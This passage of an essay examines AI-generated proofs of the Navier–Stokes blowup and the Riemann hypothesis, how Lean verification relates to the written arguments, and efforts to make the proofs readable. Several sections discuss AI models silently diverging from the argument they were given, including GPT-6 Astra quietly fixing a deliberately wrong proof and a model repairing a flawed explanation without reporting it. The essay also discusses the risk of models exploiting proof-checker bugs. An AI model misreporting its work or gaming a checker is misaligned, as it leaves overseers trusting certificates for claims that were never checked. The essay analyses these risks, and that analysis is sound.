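The code gives people assurance, but a reader could hardly get this outline from its 230,000 lines. The paper is the version that could help people understand the proof.

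### A wrong proof that became a right one

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Press reports didn't always distinguish the Lean proof from the written one. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness, which readers could easily take to include the written argument.

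Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show why it doesn't. One of their examples is a simple claim about a polynomial:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1

They wrote a wrong proof of it, in which they factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. The first factor is also negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the claim. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the wrong argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the written proof was right.

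In another example, the written proof was correct, but the model left out its main step and gave Lean a more direct argument.

Bastounis and colleagues trace this mismatch to the way models produce Lean proofs. A model revises its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and Lean has no access to the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model must depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

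### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which finds a function from its rate of change, F, in a certain direction. The method splits F into waves and divides each wave by a number that depends on its frequency. Some of these numbers are very small, and dividing by them magnifies the waves, so F must be smoother than the solution to compensate. In the paper, a bound on m derivatives of the solution requires a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem requires a bound on m + 5.

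A rough calculation shows where the four extra derivatives come from. With m + 4 derivatives of F under control, a wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/k^(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies this by k^m, and the division can multiply it by another k, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions there are about k waves with frequencies near k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. With only three extra derivatives, it would behave like the sum of 1/k, which is infinite. The Lean proof relies on a general result that leaves 1/k⁴, so it needs a fifth extra derivative.

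The written lemma is therefore stronger than the Lean theorem. It still looks right, because this calculation is most of its proof. The difference also does not seem to affect the rest of the argument, which needs only some fixed number of extra derivatives and uses functions that have derivatives of every order.

The other difference is larger. Near the end, the paper proves that two solutions with the same starting point and the same force must be identical, so no other solution can avoid the blowup. One step bounds the effect of the difference between the two solutions' pressures. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between their velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and there is no simple way to convert it into the paper's. The paper justifies its bound by citing a published theorem about certain transforms,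 while the Lean proof uses a special case that is easier to prove, perhaps because the model would otherwise have had to formalise the published theorem first.

None of this casts doubt on the blowup theorem. The Lean proof doesn't use the paper's pressure bound, so it would hold even if the bound were wrong, but it also provides no assurance that the bound is right. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says the dispute is about whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and only want mathematicians to review it as they would any other.

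Their abstract goes a little further, warning that such a check may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. When a written lemma and a Lean theorem make the same claim, the lemma is true even if its written proof has a gap.

### What a stronger reader can hide

OpenAI had in effect built one link of an explanation chain. A stronger model found a proof, and GPT-6 Astra had to restate it in a form Lean would accept. Proving a step differently may be a good sign, since students who can prove a lemma in their own way usually understand it better than those who can only copy the proof.

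M3 may succeed even if E4 is flawed, because it can repair E4 without telling anyone. If M3's success counts as evidence that E4 was correct, M4 may earn a reward for a flawed explanation. P could then read a text based on the flawed version, with a certificate for the repaired one. M3 should have to report every step it changed.

One alternative is to translate the finished Lean proof back into English. Bastounis and colleagues reply that someone would then have to check that translation too. That is true, but the translation would start from a correct proof, so any mistakes would come from the translation itself and not from earlier errors that were corrected only in the Lean version.

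Developers could also write a Lean statement for every numbered lemma in a paper and have people compare the two. The difference between m + 4 and m + 5 would then be easy to see. Lean would check that each lemma is true, so a mistake in the written proof of one lemma couldn't make the next one false. Models could help with the comparison. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which passage they suspected, it described each of the two differences in a little over three minutes. But this doesn't show how many differences it would miss or wrongly report if it checked the whole paper without their guidance.

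### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of telling whether an arbitrary program will stop. In their example, a textbook author lists infinitely many polynomials and picks one, p. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, x₂, …) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

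The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. A translator with a device that solved the halting problem could try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each time using the device to check whether a search for a solution would ever stop. If one search would run forever, the equation for that n has no solution, so r exists. But if every equation has a solution, the translator will keep checking forever and never find out that r doesn't exist. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other method works for every polynomial either, if there are at least nine x's. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

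Lean may not catch the mistake. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so r doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

This theorem applies only to a translator that must always either translate correctly or declare that the text has no faithful translation. It doesn't cover a translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell", or one that asks the author to prove that n exists. People can't decide every such case either, but they have translated many proofs into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues promise further articles on how to design trustworthy translators. The two versions of OpenAI's proof differ because the model was free to prove the steps differently, not because of the limit this theorem describes.

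A project by Meta is much better evidence of the practical difficulty. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. For one book, it reported formalising 56% of the target statements. A reader who checked those formalised statements couldn't find one without a fatal error. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other AIs had done most of the checking for faithfulness. These errors were more serious than those in the Navier–Stokes case, because when a formalised statement is wrong, Lean verifies a different claim from the one intended. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists the project among the year's milestones.

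### Answers before understanding

Even if the two versions matched perfectly, it would still be unclear how much a verified answer is worth before people understand it. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that it is worth rather little and calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Technical debt is a programmers' term for the work that a quick, messy solution leaves for later. In mathematics, that work includes simplifying a proof, explaining it and learning to use its ideas. Cohn thinks nobody can learn these ideas passively, however good the teacher.

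He argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated. People who don't understand a subject tend to ask the wrong questions about it, so correct answers may not help them. He also points to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully.

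In that example, mathematicians also lack assurance that Mochizuki's proof is right. If Lean had verified it, they could have used the conjecture in their own work without understanding the proof. Hales, who values mathematics above all for its reliability, notes that any theorem in Lean's main library can be used in further proofs. Bastounis and colleagues grant that bare true-or-false results "can certainly be useful", but warn that one mistranslated statement in a shared library could undermine everything built on it.

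The Navier–Stokes result fits Cohn's view fairly well. Quanta Magazine explains that the blowup has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules. Most of the result's value must therefore come from what people learn from the proof.

Mathematicians have begun to learn from OpenAI's written proof. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) completed a two-part account of it, claiming no original mathematics and noting where they had changed a step. On 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's announcement, they followed it with their own proof, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026). They remove several stages of the construction and solve for groups of corrections together instead of one after another. They also show that an arbitrarily small force is enough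 for blowup if the fluid is already moving at the start.

This is good evidence of understanding, since they explained the argument in their own words and then adapted it. It also gives the written version some of the review that Lean couldn't. Letovsky suggests that such work is possible because the proof a model happens to find may have equivalent versions that are easier to understand. On this view, a verified but ugly proof is a useful starting point from which people or programs can search for a clearer one.

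Cohn worries partly about who will do this work, because mathematicians get less credit for improving a proof than for finding one. Competition makes the problem worse. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Levent Alpöge on closely related equations, called the first AI-generated proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned a more elegant version, but published early after OpenAI heard about their progress. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of one of the papers.

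Lei and Ren also had a famous theorem to work on and a written proof that began with a physical explanation. In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, about half of them unverified at the time, and few of those are likely to be read as carefully. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will attract readers, but it was released as Lean code with a short note, so they have much less written explanation to work from.

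## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the effort to make it readable

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal Claude model. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note, with no written argument that could differ from the code. Within a day, mathematicians had excellent reason to believe the hypothesis. People and models then began turning the code into something a mathematician could read, which is the closest thing so far to a real descent.

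In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the code is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written. Alpöge first said there was no paper because a written version came to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The real document had about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspected most of it was unnecessary.

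### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request, shows how Euler turned this sum into a product with one factor for each prime number. The function therefore carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points have a real part of exactly ½.

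If so, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate can't be off by more than about 550. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes that leave a particular remainder, such as 1 when divided by 4.

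### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published some advice on AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). As Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises it, people should ask four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one?
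2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks each step?

Buzzard was writing about the hundreds of papers OpenAI had released in October. In a passage quoted by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), he estimated that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was one of the paper's corollaries.

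The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the easiest thing to check. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two files contain everything Alpöge claims to have proved. The main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

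Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

The code could still have proved the wrong statement, for example by redefining the zeta function so that the theorem became trivial. To rule this out, volunteers stated the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this version with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found that they were the same.

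### Why one checker was not enough

A year earlier, most people would have been satisfied with Lean's own kernel. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that as they wrote longer proofs, people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has never seen a model try this without being told to. But the bugs were real, and Lean's developers published two reports on them in August.

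They responded by adding more kernels. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it accepts only proofs consistent with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that con-leche could still go wrong if the software that compiles and runs it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, where the same bug is unlikely to exist, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method.

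Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote the Riemann proof that con-leche was checking, but the evidence for that proof doesn't rest on Claude's work alone. Lean's official kernel had checked the consistency proof, and two older kernels that don't depend on con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof. These kernels are ordinary programs written separately by different people, so they are much less likely to miss the same errors than several language models are.

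The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one construction in the proof and gave no verdict. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes. lean4lean reached its time limit on five files, which needed a second run.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and reported that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Human readers could get this assurance by understanding a short statement and how the checking worked, without understanding any of the argument in the other 175,185 files.

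### An outline of the argument

The most accessible outline is in an illustrated atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the proof into one hard estimate and two fairly well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from the estimate.

The estimate concerns a weighted count of the primes and their powers. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

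G(y) = [sum of Λ(n)(y/n − 1) for all n up to y] − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where γ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G(y) measures how irregular the primes are. For y = 10, the sum covers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 and comes to about 9.11. Its expected size is 7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) must stay within about 0.046 × √y of 1.84, apart from a tiny correction. At y = 10 this allows a difference of 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.02.

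Suppose instead that the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6. It would add a wave to G(y) whose swings grow like y^0.6. The proof shows that over long stretches, such as from Y to Y^1.5, a quantity of this kind stays below a bound that grows only slightly faster than √y, say y^0.55. A wave that grew like y^0.6 would eventually exceed that bound, so the zero can't exist.

The argument needs only an upper bound, because a wave that goes down also comes back up. The actual estimate adds up such quantities for several related functions, using positive weights so that the wave from a bad zero can't disappear in the sum. This rules out zeros with real parts greater than ½. The zeta function also has a mirror symmetry, so a zero with real part 0.4 would require another with real part 0.6. All the zeros in question must therefore lie on the line.

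Most of the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. Alpöge says his argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar result for number systems built from polynomials. The idea of that method is to construct a polynomial with a repeated root at every point being counted. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each root is repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 points. This also gives only an upper limit.

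People normally detect a repeated root by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of about √x theta lifts, where x is the size of the count. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The proof also uses a lot of modern theory connecting such functions with the symmetries of equations. A non-specialist can follow the outline up to the ceiling, but would need years of background to follow this part.

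Naskręcki's atlas marks how much of the outline has been verified separately. Lean confirms that the ceiling, if assumed, implies the hypothesis. The atlas links the parts that establish the ceiling to particular lines of code, but only some of those parts have been checked individually. The complete proof covers all of them, so their correctness isn't in doubt, but it is less certain that the atlas describes their roles correctly.

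### Rubinstein's guide

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo tried to produce something closer to an ordinary paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a guide he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini as an aid to studying the proof. The guide covers only the zeta function, and he aimed for the style of classical number theory. It grew from 164 pages in the first version, on 21 November, to 265 in the second, a day later.

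Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which gives an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two other estimates, which he proves from published theorems. He then reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses in classical language. He doesn't fully prove any of the 13, and he identifies what he takes from the Lean code instead of proving. The second version works through the simplest case in full, and Rubinstein lists what remains to be written up.

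A reader who finishes this guide would understand how the hypothesis follows from the 13 statements, but not why those statements are true. Similarly, the Hugh at the top of the tree understands how the subanswers fit together and trusts the rest. But 13 precise statements in familiar terms are much easier for experts to work on than 17 million lines, since each specialist can take the statement closest to their field.

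The guide is also less certain to be correct than the code, because Lean did not check the prose. The models that helped write it may have misread the proof or filled a gap with something familiar, as GPT-3 did when it summarised books. Someone could test the guide by writing each of the 13 hypotheses in Lean and trying to derive it from Alpöge's theorems. Any failure would show which part of the guide to correct.

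Other attempts to describe the code show how hard it is to interpret automatically. The interactive map uses a classifier to assign each file to a field of mathematics, but the classifier agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. The map also uses another volunteer's work to show where each step in Alpöge's account of the discovery seems to appear in the code, but the evidence for some of these locations is weak.

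### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers on a project called rh-trim had little success at first in shortening the proof. When they removed code that the main theorems didn't use, they could cut only about 8%, and the smaller version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, most of the rest builds the tools that the argument needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library had never included. So the part that is new to number theorists is much shorter than the full code.

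On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a complete rewrite in two editions. The table shows how long each version would take to read at 100 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year. That speed is made up, and it is quite fast for unfamiliar mathematics.

| Edition | Lines of code | Files | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million | 175,187 | 85 years |
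| Readable | About 300,000 | 801 | 18 months |
| Compact | About 76,000 | 792 | 5 months |

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one for the sake of a clearer structure, and it comes with documentation and a navigation guide. A mathematician would probably learn more per hour from the readable edition, so the reading times exaggerate the compact edition's advantage.

Sernau has disclosed only part of the method. Jay quotes him as saying that he expanded all the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then packed the definitions up again. This makes it possible to find simplifications that involve more than one file. For example, one file might prove a bound for every whole number while another uses it only for the number 2. Someone tidying each file separately would keep the general proof, but someone reading the flat version would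 easily see that a few lines about the number 2 are enough.

Expanding definitions wasn't enough for some parts, which needed completely different arguments. These allowed the team, for example, to remove everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about certain number systems. The new version still proves the same theorems, so it is fine for someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true. But because some of the arguments changed, someone studying how the internal model reached its answer would need the original.

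On 26 November, Rubinstein reported that the compact edition had passed every check. Its five theorems matched the original statements, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours.

Lean ignores comments, so it does not check the readable edition's documentation. Jay reports that, according to the project's README, Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people mostly gave direction and suggestions. Jay also reports Sernau's warning that only machines had verified the proof. No mathematician had read it through, and there was no accompanying paper.

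Jay estimates that the compact code would come to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes the original came to 250,000 pages. With Alpöge's corrected figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, since a line in the compact edition probably contains more of the proof than a line in the original. But both are within the range of proofs mathematicians have read before.

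### Tao's ordering and the first lectures

Tao compared the proof with two others that Alpöge and his collaborators announced on the same day, both about fluids becoming infinitely fast with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the three in order of how "digested" they are:

- The proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has a paper that people can read.
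- The proof for the Navier–Stokes equations has a paper that is technically readable, and its general strategy is clear, but it needs proper writing up.
- The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis exists only in Lean.

All three have Lean versions, so they differ much more in how well people can understand them than in how certain the results are. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof used the full power of modern work in several areas of number theory and geometry. He expected it to take some time to digest, but saw one advantage in having a human author to ask.

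That helps less than it might seem to, because Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting but it then far outpaced him. He admits he has little mastery of some of the theory, and he intends to understand the argument himself before writing it up properly. Mathematicians can ask him why he tried an approach, but they may do better to ask Claude about the details of some later steps.

The argument may use only concepts that people already have. The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the argument that amounts to a new kind of mathematics. He notes that he isn't a mathematician, and it is early to judge. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If both are right, the main obstacles are length and breadth. Few people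 know all the relevant fields, but a group of specialists could cover them.

Experts had begun to explain the proof to one another by December. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. The lecture came only eleven days after the release, which suggests that specialists could already say something useful about the argument. But an hour-long outline is far from a full account of the hard estimate.

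### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. In principle, they say, anyone with enough skill can go through a proof and see for themselves that its conclusion is true. In practice, mathematicians often rely on one another, and their written proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. But because people can understand these proofs, they can discuss them, find the errors and reuse the ideas. On this view, a formal proof that nobody can follow lacks what mathematicians most want from a proof.

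Sutherland published the Lean files and instructions, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. One reply is therefore that the Lean proof doesn't require taking anybody's word for it either. De Toffoli and Duede could fairly answer that running a program is different from seeing why a theorem is true. Someone who repeats the checks is trusting software instead of an author. That trust may be very well founded, but it only assures them that the theorem is true and doesn't help them understand why.

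Another proposed proof of the same hypothesis shows why a readable proof still needs to be verified. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it, and Vakil added a note saying so. This doesn't refute De Toffoli and Duede, who don't claim that a readable argument must be correct. But a mathematician who had to build on one of the two proofs would be wise to choose the one Alpöge released, even though it is unreadable.

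Because their definition requires a proof to be intelligible to people, it also has the odd consequence that Alpöge's code could become a proof next year, unchanged, if somebody learned to follow it. De Toffoli and Duede could accept this, since they think of proof partly as something a community does. Others may find it more natural to call the code a proof that nobody understands yet. Philosophers had a similar argument after 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps.

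"Empty triumph" is too harsh. Mathematicians have spent decades proving results that depend on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the hypothesis is true. Such results needed only assurance that the hypothesis holds, not an understanding of its proof. The Riemann proof is therefore a better counterexample to Cohn's view of unreadable answers than the Navier–Stokes proof, which had few immediate consequences.

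Most mathematicians seem likely to accept the result and keep looking for an explanation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to Torres's summary of his post, considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available but expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

### How this differs from an explanation chain

In an explanation chain, M3 would learn from M4, M2 from M3, and so on. Here, most people and models went back to Alpöge's code. Rubinstein's guide and Naskręcki's atlas explain that source separately, so a mistake in one doesn't automatically pass to the other. When models summarised books, each summary relied on the ones below it, so mistakes could pass upward. But everyone who explains the proof from the code has to work through all of its difficulty. Someone starting now could begin a real chain by working from the readable edition, which would avoid much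 of that difficulty.

The work also didn't clearly pass from stronger models to weaker ones. Claude rewrote a proof by Claude, so any capability gap there was probably small. The best hint that a weaker model could do this work comes from an online commenter whom Jay quotes. The commenter had reportedly rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines before Sernau's version appeared, using GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two recent models, on a $100 subscription. If that is accurate, a cheap public model could restate much of an unreleased model's argument.

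However much the rewriters changed the Lean proof, the kernels would accept it only if it still proved the same five theorems. The formal versions therefore couldn't lose a little accuracy at every link in the chain. Sernau's team could try drastic simplifications without first understanding everything they removed, because a bad one would fail. Most superhuman answers can't be checked this way, so a team simplifying an AI's economic plan, for example, might remove the part that made it work.

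Experts guided the work throughout. Alpöge spent months steering Claude, Sernau's team directed the rewriting, and Rubinstein chose to aim for the language of classical number theory. They could recognise when a model was heading in a useful direction, even if they couldn't follow every step. An explanation chain would not have this guidance in a field with no human experts.

Nobody has yet published a test of whether the guides give readers understanding, but there are good mathematical questions for such a test. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but also has zeros off the line. Anyone who understands Alpöge's proof should be able to explain where it fails for that function. A short answer is that the function has no product over the primes, but a reader could learn that from the outline alone.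 A harder question is what happens to the ceiling if the chain of theta lifts is only half as long. A reader who could explain that would have understood part of the hard estimate.
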